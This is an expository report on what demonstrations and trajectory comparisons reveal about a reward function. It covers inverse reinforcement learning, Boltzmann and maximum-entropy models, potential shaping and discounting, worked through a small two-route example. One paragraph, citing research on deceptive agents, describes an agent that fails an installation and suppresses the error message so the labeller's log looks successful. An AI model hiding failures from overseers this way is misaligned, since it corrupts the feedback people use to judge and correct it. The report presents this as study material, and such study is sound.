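# What trajectory comparisons reveal about a reward function, compared with demonstrations

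## Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical reward to each step of behaviour. This rule is easy to write for chess, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is much harder to write for a robot that should scramble an egg. The rule has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the aim often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

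Reward learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from people. One kind of evidence is a demonstration, which is behaviour that a person or another policy produces, presumably guided by the reward in question. Another is a comparison, where a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. Even an unlimited supply of either kind does not fully determine the reward function, because different functions can lead to exactly the same demonstrations or exactly the same comparisons. The ambiguity that remains after seeing all the demonstrations differs from the ambiguity that remains after seeing all the comparisons.

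Work on demonstrations came first. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour and identified a problem they called "degeneracy", in which many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Work on trajectory preferences followed around 2012, with *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) and *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) were the first to work out formally what comparisons leave undetermined about the reward function. Their paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, first circulated in 2022, analyses demonstrations and comparisons in one framework.

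### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition rule $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over start states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A terminal state is a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

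A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour from a start state onward, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ A segment is a finite piece of a trajectory and may begin in any state. The return of either one is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives one step later counts nine tenths as much.

The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from there on, and the Q-function is the return to expect after taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

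$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr)$$

A star marks the same quantities for the best possible policy, so that $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. The optimal advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Since $V^*(s)$ is the largest Q-value in the state, the optimal advantage is 0 for the best actions and negative for the others. In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions with zero advantage. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this condition is slightly stricter than maximising the expected return from the start, because a policy can maximise that return and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits.

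The reward here depends on the next state $s'$, while many papers let it depend only on the state and action, or on the state alone. The dependence on $s'$ matters little as long as the transition rule stays fixed, because replacing $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states leaves every value and Q-value unchanged. If the transition rule changes, the average changes too, and two rewards that used to give the same values may give different ones.

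### Two routes to an exit

This report uses one small example throughout. An agent begins in a single start state and can go "short" or "long". The short route passes through state A and reaches the exit in 2 steps. The long route passes through B, C and D and takes 4 steps. Only the first choice affects the route, because the two actions available in each later state lead to the same next state. Each step gives a reward of -1, the exit is a terminal state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

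| Route | States | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Start, A, Exit | −1, −1 | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 |
| Long | Start, B, C, D, Exit | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439 |

The value of the start state is therefore −1.9. The optimal advantage there is 0 for going short and −3.439 + 1.9 = −1.539 for going long. In the other states, both actions have advantage 0.

### Demonstrations

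Inferring a reward from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to use it to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward for building an agent that performs well. Both uses require a model of how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward, and most work uses one of three such models.

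The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Ng and Russell assumed this, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts its definition of the problem with an optimal expert. In the example, an optimal demonstrator takes the short route every time.

Real people sometimes take the wrong turning, which the optimal model rules out altogether. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

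$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A^*(s,a'))}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ determines how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator in the example goes short 82.3% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, about 99%. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the choice approaches a coin toss. Some papers use $Q^*$ instead of $A^*$ in the formula, which gives the same probabilities because $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action in a state and cancels.

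There is something odd about this model. $Q^*$ values an action as if the demonstrator were going to act perfectly from the next step on, and yet the model itself predicts more mistakes. The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model treats the later steps in the same way as the present one. Its demonstrator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

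where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and $\alpha = 1/\beta$ is the weight on it. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with $Q^*$ giving way to a "soft" Q-function:

$$Q^S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^S(S',a'))\right]$$

The soft Q-function replaces the ordinary Q-function's maximum over the next actions with a smoothed maximum, which grows when a state offers several good ways to continue. The model thus favours plans that leave room for error. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with connections that is slightly faster if the traveller misses none of them. An optimal traveller may well pick the connections, but someone who expects to slip up occasionally may prefer the direct train.

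The entropy is "causal" because it measures the randomness of each choice given only what the agent knows at the time, which is the current state and what came before it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes this from the randomness of the environment's transitions and recommends the causal version wherever transitions are random. In the two-route example, the MCE and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators behave identically because every state after the first step offers two interchangeable actions. Both routes therefore get the same entropy bonus, and the gap between them stays at 1.539.

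### Comparisons

A person may recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Akrour and colleagues considered swarms of robots, where the goal is set for the swarm as a whole and the expert cannot say what reward an individual robot should get or how it should move, but can still rank what the robots do. They also describe a drawback of learning from preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a trajectory assumed to be better than any the learner will produce, while a learner from preferences gets its information in small pieces, finding out each time only whether its latest attempt beats the best so far.

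Researchers differ in what they ask people to compare. Akrour and colleagues used whole trajectories. Wilson and colleagues used pairs of short runs from the same state, reasoning that short runs are easier to assess. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds that generally began in different states, and they acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret. For example, a clip that starts with the robot on its back looks worse than one that starts with it standing, whatever the robot does next.

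The usual model of the answers is the Boltzmann comparison. For two segments $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$,

$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1))}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $\zeta_2$ are $\beta\,(G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1))$. This is the Bradley-Terry model. It works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Mistakes are common when the returns are close and become rarer as the gap grows. Modelling a labeller who instead judges by regret, the sum of the negated optimal advantages along a segment, requires a different formula.

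For the two full routes with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the short route an 82.3% chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also fixed $\beta$ at 1 but left out discounting, so their version scores the routes −2 and −4 and raises that chance to 88.1%.

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also takes the short route 82.3% of the time. The two figures match because, in this layout, the routes differ only in the choice at the start. Comparisons can cover much more than that choice. For example, a labeller can compare the first step of the short route, from Start to A, with the last step of the long route, from D to the exit. Both steps have a reward of −1, so the labeller should choose each one half the time. A demonstrator never chooses between these two steps, because it chooses only among the actions available in its current state.

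### What unlimited data can settle

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes in a reward function and returns data. For Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, $f(R)$ is a policy. For noisy comparisons, it is the full list of preference probabilities, one for each pair that the labeller might see. Let $R^*$ be the true reward. Having unlimited data means knowing $f(R^*)$ exactly: if the labeller judges the two routes often enough, the learner can work out the 82.3% to as many decimals as it likes. A reasonable learner then settles on some reward $R_H$ that fits, in the sense that

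$$f(R_H) = f(R^*)$$

Usually many reward functions fit the data. Reward functions that would produce exactly the same data form an equivalence class, and the data can't be used to choose between them. Which member the learner selects therefore depends on its design, such as a bias towards simple functions. These classes divide the set of all possible reward functions into the invariance partition of $f$.

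*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already grouped rewards into equivalence classes, putting together those that have the same optimal policies in every environment. It argued that some differences within a class are a matter of units, such as the difference between rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in four states. The framework of Skalse and colleagues is more general because each data source has its own classes. These classes typically depend on the environment too, since $f$ may involve the transition rule and the discount. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) states that MCE-style demonstrations in one fixed MDP leave open a subspace of rewards, and that the subspace depends on the MDP.

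To set two sources side by side, Skalse and colleagues say that $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$ if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

If $g$ is another data source, this means that data from $f$ carry at least as much information about the reward as data from $g$. But $g$ can also be something we want to compute from the learned reward, such as an optimal policy. The condition then means that every reward compatible with the data gives the right answer, so the remaining ambiguity about the reward doesn't affect the result.

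Anything computed from $f$ is at least as ambiguous about the reward as $f$ itself. Suppose $g(R) = h(f(R))$ for some function $h$. If two rewards give the same $f$, they also give the same $g$, because $h$ receives the same input both times. For example, subtracting its maximum in each state from the optimal Q-function gives the optimal advantage. Applying the exponential formula to the advantage gives the Boltzmann-rational policy, and picking that policy's most likely actions in each state gives the optimal actions. Each step either preserves the ambiguity or increases it.

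The noisy Boltzmann-rational demonstrator therefore leaves the reward function no more ambiguous than the flawless one does, and clearly less ambiguous in the example. The flawless demonstrator reveals only that short is better than long. The noisy one goes short 82.3% of the time, and anyone who knows that $\beta = 1$ can take the log-odds and recover the gap of 1.539.

The relation does not rank every pair of sources. Two sources may each distinguish rewards that the other cannot, and then neither is "no more ambiguous" than the other. The relation also does not measure how much ambiguity there is, so Skalse and Abate add a distance between reward functions and take the diameter of an equivalence class, the largest distance between two of its members.

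### Reward transformations

The practical way to describe an equivalence class is to list the changes that keep a reward inside it. A data source "determines the reward up to" a set of changes if those changes can turn any reward into every other reward that gives the same data, and into no others.

Potential shaping is the best known. Choose a function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, with $\Phi = 0$ at terminal states, and set

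$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this never alters which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. Along a segment of $n$ steps the added terms cancel in pairs, and only the two ends remain:

$$G'(\zeta) = G(\zeta) + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over a whole trajectory, $\gamma^n$ goes to zero, so the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The value and every Q-value in a state $s$ drop by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages don't change.

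Shaping can make a reward look very different. If state A has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0, the step from Start to A now pays −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and the step from A to the exit pays −1 − 5 = −6. The return of the short route is still 3.5 − 5.4 = −1.9, although someone reading the new rewards might conclude that the person likes being in A and hates leaving. The return of the first step alone rises from −1 to 3.5, so a labeller who judges single steps would give different answers under the two rewards.

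If $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ at every start state, the shaping is $k$-initial and shifts the return of every trajectory by the same amount. With a potential of 2 at the start and 0 elsewhere, the two routes have returns of −3.9 and −5.439, still 1.539 apart. The example has only one start state, so every potential is $k$-initial for some $k$. With several start states, shaping can also shift trajectories from different starts by different amounts. The requirement that $\Phi$ be zero at terminal states also matters when episodes can end at different times. Skalse and Abate leave this requirement out of their definition, so the two papers' definitions differ.

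Successor redistribution changes the rewards across an action's possible next states while keeping their expected value. Suppose a lift takes the agent to A or B with equal chance, and the reward is −1 either way. Changing the two rewards to 9 and −11 leaves the average at −1. The optimal Q-function uses only the average, so the change does not affect it or any demonstrator model built on it. Redistribution also permits any change to the reward of a transition that cannot happen, such as a jump straight from Start to the exit. In the two-route example, each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards of these impossible transitions.

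Masking changes the reward arbitrarily on a chosen set of transitions and leaves it unchanged on all others. The sets that matter most are the impossible transitions, which have probability zero, and the unreachable transitions, which appear in no trajectory from a start state. The unreachable set is larger. For example, if the building had a cellar with a door leading up to A but no way down, the transition from the cellar to A would be possible but unreachable.

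A few other transformations come up less often. Positive linear scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. In all the noisy models above, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects the probabilities, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The learner can therefore recover the scale only if it knows $\beta$ in advance. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation can rescale the rewards of individual transitions unevenly, as long as it keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero.

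An optimality-preserving transformation is the loosest of these changes that still keeps every optimal action optimal and every other action not. Formally, $R'$ qualifies if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma \Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old reward. $\Psi$ plays the part of the new optimal value function. Raising the cost of each step on the long route from 1 to 50 is such a transformation. An optimal demonstrator goes short before the change and after it, while a Boltzmann-rational one with $\beta = 1$, who used to take the long route about one time in six, practically never takes it again.

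## What demonstrations fix

How much demonstrations reveal about the reward depends on how the demonstrator chooses. The results here apply when the learner knows exactly how they choose. A later section covers mistaken assumptions about the demonstrator.

### An optimal demonstrator

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. A reward $R'$ therefore fits the demonstrations if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies the inequality that defines these transformations. The inequality requires that, in each state $s$, the expected sum of the reward for an action and the value $\Psi$ of the next state equals $\Psi(s)$ for the actions that the demonstrator takes and is less for all others. Every state has at least one action that reaches equality, so $\Psi(s)$ is the largest such sum available in $s$. $\Psi$ therefore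 satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function of $R'$.

The inequality also works as a recipe for building rewards that fit. Pick any value for each non-terminal state, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they reach equality, and give the other actions anything lower. Here is one result for the two-route example, starting from values of 10 for the start, 20 for A, 5 for B, 0 for C and −10 for D:

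| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | −1 | 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 |
| A to Exit | −1 | 20 |
| Start to B | −1 | anything below 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |
| B to C | −1 | 5 − 0.9 × 0 = 5 |
| C to D | −1 | 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 9 |
| D to Exit | −1 | −10 |

If the step from Start to B has a reward of 5, the short route has a return of 10 and the long one 9.5. An optimal demonstrator still takes the short route every time, so no number of optimal demonstrations could distinguish this reward function from the original. The original gave every step the same negative reward, while the new one gives a negative reward for the first step of the short route and a positive reward for the first step of the long route.

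The theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. Without this assumption, an action that never appears in the data might be as good as the ones that do, and a reward of 0 everywhere would fit any behaviour. Suppose both routes took two steps and the demonstrator always used the same one out of habit. A learner that makes the assumption would wrongly conclude that the other route is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild error, because whatever is optimal under the learned reward is still optimal under the true one.

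A learner that correctly allows for the demonstrator's habits can do worse. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator sometimes leaves out optimal actions, rewards with different sets of optimal policies can produce the same demonstrations. The learner may then infer a reward under which the unused route is equally good when it is actually terrible.

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states it never visits. Actual demonstrations are trajectories, and in the example an optimal demonstrator's trajectories contain only Start, A and the exit. Skalse and colleagues show that some $\Psi$ must still satisfy the inequality everywhere, but the learner now knows which actions reach equality only for the visited states, so any action could be the best one in B, C and D.

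For example, suppose one of the two actions in D has a reward of 100 and the other −1. Someone who knew that the demonstrator would use both actions in D could reject this reward function, because it makes one of them much better than the other. The trajectories don't rule it out, but they do limit the reward for the step from Start to B. D is now worth 100 and B is worth −1 − 0.9 + 81 = 79.1, so the demonstrator would have taken the long route unless that step had a reward below −1.9 − 0.9 × 79.1 = −73.09. A learned reward function can thus place a reward of 100 in a corridor the demonstrator never entered, provided that it also gives a large enough penalty for entering.

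Optimal demonstrations also reveal little about how the inferior options compare. If the example also had a medium route of three steps, with a return of −2.71, the demonstrator would still always take the short route, so the demonstrations would not show whether the medium route is better than the long one. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal demonstrations can leave the ranking of policies undetermined in every environment larger than a single state with two actions. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, many reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy. To choose the second-best policy over the third, such an algorithm needs a reward that ranks them correctly.

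### Why mistakes are informative

With two routes, the learner could already infer the gap of 1.539 from the 82.3% share of short trips. With the medium route added, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the short route 60.3% of the time, the medium route 26.8% and the long route 12.9%. The logarithm of 26.8/12.9 is about 0.73, which is the difference between the medium and long returns. The learner can therefore rank even the two routes that the demonstrator usually avoids, and measure the difference between their returns.

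Demonstrations can show how much better one route is than another because people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If someone took the wrong turn 17.7% of the time regardless of the stakes, we could infer from their choices which route is better, but not by how much.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether imperfect behaviour is more informative when data are limited. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and in each the true reward was one of 64 candidates. The learner knew the exact type and strength of the irrationality, saw up to 30 steps of behaviour, and computed the probability of each candidate. They measured success by log loss, which is low when the learner assigns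 a high probability to the true reward.

For seven of the eight irrationalities, all but a distorted perception of gains and losses, some strength of the bias led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour. Optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control and then Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$. Chan and colleagues also prove that there are problems in which rational behaviour gives no information about the reward, while some irrational behaviour gives as much as possible.

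In their driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like going fast, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays put if they don't. Only the short-sighted driver's behaviour depends on whether they like speed, so only that behaviour can reveal the preference.

Too much noise doesn't help either, and the best amount depends on the size of the gaps. In the two-route example, a demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ would take the long route about once in 4.8 million trips, so any dataset of ordinary size would look as if it came from an optimal demonstrator. With unlimited data this difficulty disappears, and the same reward functions remain consistent with the demonstrations for every positive $\beta$.

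### From choice frequencies back to a reward

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Their proof works backwards from the policy to the reward through the intermediate quantities.

The first step recovers the optimal advantages from the choice probabilities. The most likely action in each state is an optimal one and has an advantage of 0, so comparing any other action with it gives

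$$A^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

For the long route this is $\log(0.177/0.823) = -1.539$. The policy and the advantages contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other.

The second step asks which rewards share the same advantages. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ do, and let $\Phi(s) = V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(s)$ be the difference between their optimal values. Shaping $R_1$ with this potential lowers its Q-values by $\Phi(s)$, which gives

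$$Q_1^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = A^*(s,a) + V_1^*(s) - V_1^*(s) + V_2^*(s) = Q_2^*(s,a)$$

After the shaping, then, the two rewards have the same optimal Q-function.

The last step goes from the Q-function to the reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')\right] = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(S',a')\right]$$

The right side depends only on the Q-function, so two rewards with the same Q-function have the same expected reward for every action and can differ only by successor redistribution. If the reward depends only on the state and action, no such redistribution is possible, which leaves potential shaping as the only ambiguity.

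This ambiguity is much smaller than the one that optimal demonstrations leave. In the two-route example, using the optimal value function as the potential turns each reward into the advantage of the action taken. Every step then has a reward of 0 except the one from Start to B, which has a reward of −1.539. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave identically under both reward functions, even though the original describes a person who dislikes every step and the new one describes a person who dislikes only the step from Start to B.

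The two rewards also agree on the difference in expected return between any two policies. Shaping subtracts the average potential of the start states from every policy's expected return, and successor redistribution doesn't change expected returns. Skalse and Abate conclude that any reward that fits Boltzmann-rational demonstrations ranks all policies correctly, as long as the transition rule and discount stay the same. A reward that fits optimal demonstrations is guaranteed only to have the right optimal policies.

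The learner loses little by seeing trajectories instead of the policy. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives every action some probability, so it eventually visits every reachable state. According to Skalse and colleagues, the reward of unreachable transitions is the only additional thing that trajectories leave undetermined. In the example, the learner will see many trips through B, C and D. If one of the actions in D carried a prize of 100, the learner would see the demonstrator strongly prefer that action.

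### The maximum causal entropy demonstrator

The MCE demonstrator, who takes their own future randomness into account, leaves the same ambiguity. Their choice probabilities stay the same if every soft Q-value in a state shifts by the same amount, and the smoothed maximum in the soft Q-function passes that shift on to the preceding state. Skalse and colleagues find that these shifts correspond exactly to potential shaping, and that successor redistribution again adds further ambiguity.

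For this demonstrator there is even an explicit formula for all the rewards that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the policy doesn't change over time and $\beta = 1$, it becomes

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[\nu(S')\right]$$

where $\nu$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $\nu$ gives exactly one reward, and $\nu$ turns out to be the soft value function of that reward. The observed behaviour supplies the first term, and the learner has to get $\nu$ from somewhere else.

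In the two-route example, the exit must have a reward of 0, which determines $\nu$ there. The exit offers two interchangeable actions, and the model adds their entropy of $\log 2$ at every step, so the exit's soft value is $0.693/(1 - 0.9) = 6.93$. If the learner assigns this value to every other state too, the formula gives a reward of 0.499 for going short, −1.040 for going long and 0 for everything else. The two routes' rewards again differ by 1.539.

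The two noisy models leave the same kind of ambiguity, but the same choice frequencies can lead to different rewards depending on which model the learner uses. This is because only the MCE model gives a bonus to states with several good ways to continue.

Economists knew about this ambiguity well before machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 on dynamic discrete choice, the economic study of sequential decisions. It also describes an econometric and a machine learning convention for selecting one reward from the class. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares and proves how accurately a learner can reconstruct it from a limited number of demonstrations. Such guarantees apply to the selected reward and give no evidence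 that it is the person's own.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for rewards that depend on the state and action. Demonstrations again fix the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that the expert encounters with probability zero.

### Demonstrators who discount differently

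All of these results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. With $k = 1$, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, falling steeply at first and then levelling off.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30. Going home at any point gives 0. At the start, with $k = 1$, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting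 is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

There is consequently more than one way to act "optimally". Skalse and Abate define three:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A naïve person makes the best plan at each moment without foreseeing the change of mind. They buy the membership and then go home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and doesn't buy the membership.

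With Boltzmann noise added, each type becomes a model of a demonstrator. For the naïve and sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate prove that the demonstrations determine the reward up to changes that shift the relevant Q-function by one constant per state. These changes are the counterpart of potential shaping, but the shaping formula no longer applies, and one has to work out the new reward backwards from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate leave the exact ambiguity for the resolute type open, because its Q-function also depends on time.

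Problems arise when someone uses the learned reward to train an agent with exponential discounting, as most reinforcement learning does. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-route example discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$. The short route is then worth −1.5 and the long one −2.083, so with $\beta = 1$ the demonstrator takes the short route 64.2% of the time. Now suppose the reward for the step from Start to A rises by 1, to 0, and the reward for the step from D to the exit rises by 4, to 3. The second bonus comes three steps later and has a weight of 1/4, so both routes improve by exactly 1 for the demonstrator, and its behaviour doesn't change.

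For an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, the later bonus has a weight of 0.729 and is worth 2.916:

| Reward function | Discounting | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hyperbolic | −1.5 | −2.083 | Short |
| Changed | Hyperbolic | −0.5 | −1.083 | Short |
| Original | Exponential, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −1.9 | −3.439 | Short |
| Changed | Exponential, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.9 | −0.523 | Long |

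The demonstrations fit both rewards equally well, but the agent should go short under one and long under the other. So even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine which policy is optimal for this agent.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing can happen outside this example, for every true reward in nearly every environment where episodes have a maximum length. The theorem requires only that the agent's actions affect where it goes next and that the person and the agent discount a one-step delay differently. It covers all three types of demonstrator.

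How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. An agent that discounts like the demonstrator and handles changes of mind in the same way would act correctly under any reward that fits the demonstrations. The same problem arises when the demonstrator and the agent both discount exponentially but at different rates, as Skalse and Abate show in their longer paper on misspecification. In that case, the designer can at least give the agent the demonstrator's $\gamma$. But no single $\gamma$ matches a hyperbolic demonstrator. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent and the person both weight a reward one step away by 1/2, but the agent weights a reward two steps away by 1/4 and the person weights it by 1/3.

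## What noisy comparisons of returns fix

Comparisons of whole trajectories often leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as noisy demonstrations do, but comparisons of trajectory segments of any length can determine the reward almost completely.

These results assume unlimited labels from someone whose choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$. Labels without noise, or with an unknown $\beta$, carry less information.

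### From labels to returns

Let $P$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$. Solving the Boltzmann formula for the returns gives

$$G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so with $\beta = 1$ the 82.3% for the two routes again means 1.539.

The differences also have to add up. The medium route from the previous section has a return of −2.71, so the labeller prefers short to medium 69.2% of the time and medium to long 67.5% of the time. The log-odds, 0.81 and 0.729, sum to 1.539, so the labeller must prefer short to long 82.3% of the time. If the figure were 95%, no reward function would fit all three rates, which would show that this labeller does not follow the formula.

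Because differences in return add up, the learner can compare every trajectory with a single reference and work out the difference between any two. The reference's own return stays unknown, so the learner knows all the returns only up to a shared constant.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) extends this argument to labellers who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and the labeller reads the log file. If the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have attempted another installation, failed, and suppressed the error message. From comparisons involving this log, the learner learns only about the average of the two returns, weighted by how likely the labeller thinks each explanation is. If the labeller sees everything, the learner learns about the actual return instead.

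Learners rarely compute log-odds pair by pair. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a reward function by minimising a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the labeller's. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, this method finds a reward in the right equivalence class given unlimited data, as long as every pair has some chance of being sampled and the reward model can represent every reward function.

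### Whole trajectories

Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact returns of all trajectories that begin in a start state determine the reward up to a mask of unreachable transitions and zero-initial potential shaping, in which the potential is 0 at every start state. Boltzmann comparisons give the same returns up to a constant, so they determine the reward up to the same mask and $k$-initial potential shaping.

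One half of the proof shows that these changes don't affect comparisons. Unreachable transitions appear in no trajectory, so their rewards don't affect any return. The terms that shaping adds cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential at the start. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory from a start state by the same amount, $k$, so the differences between returns don't change.

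The other half shows that comparisons detect every other change. Let $R$ and $R'$ be two rewards that give the same comparisons, so that $G' = G - k$ for every trajectory from a start state. Take any reachable state $s$, a segment $\zeta$ of $n$ steps that leads there from a start state, and any continuation $\xi$ from $s$ onward. The return of the whole trajectory is $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi)$ under $R$, and the same formula holds for $R'$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

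$$G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{k - G(\zeta) + G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}$$

The right side doesn't involve the continuation, so every continuation from $s$ has the same difference in return. Call this difference $\Phi(s)$. If a continuation begins with the transition from $s$ to $s'$, its difference is $R(s,a,s') - R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s')$. Setting this equal to $\Phi(s)$ gives

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

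which is potential shaping. At a start state, the segment $\zeta$ can be empty, and $\Phi$ equals $k$. At a terminal state all further rewards are 0, and so is $\Phi$.

In the two-route example, let the potential be 1 at A and 0 everywhere else. The two rewards on the short route change from −1 and −1 to −0.1 and −2. The route's return is still −0.1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.9, so the labeller still prefers it to the long route 82.3% of the time. The formula in the proof also recovers the potential from the two reward functions. The step from Start to A has a return of −1 under the original reward function and −0.1 under the new one, and $k$ is 0, so the potential at A is (0 + 1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1.

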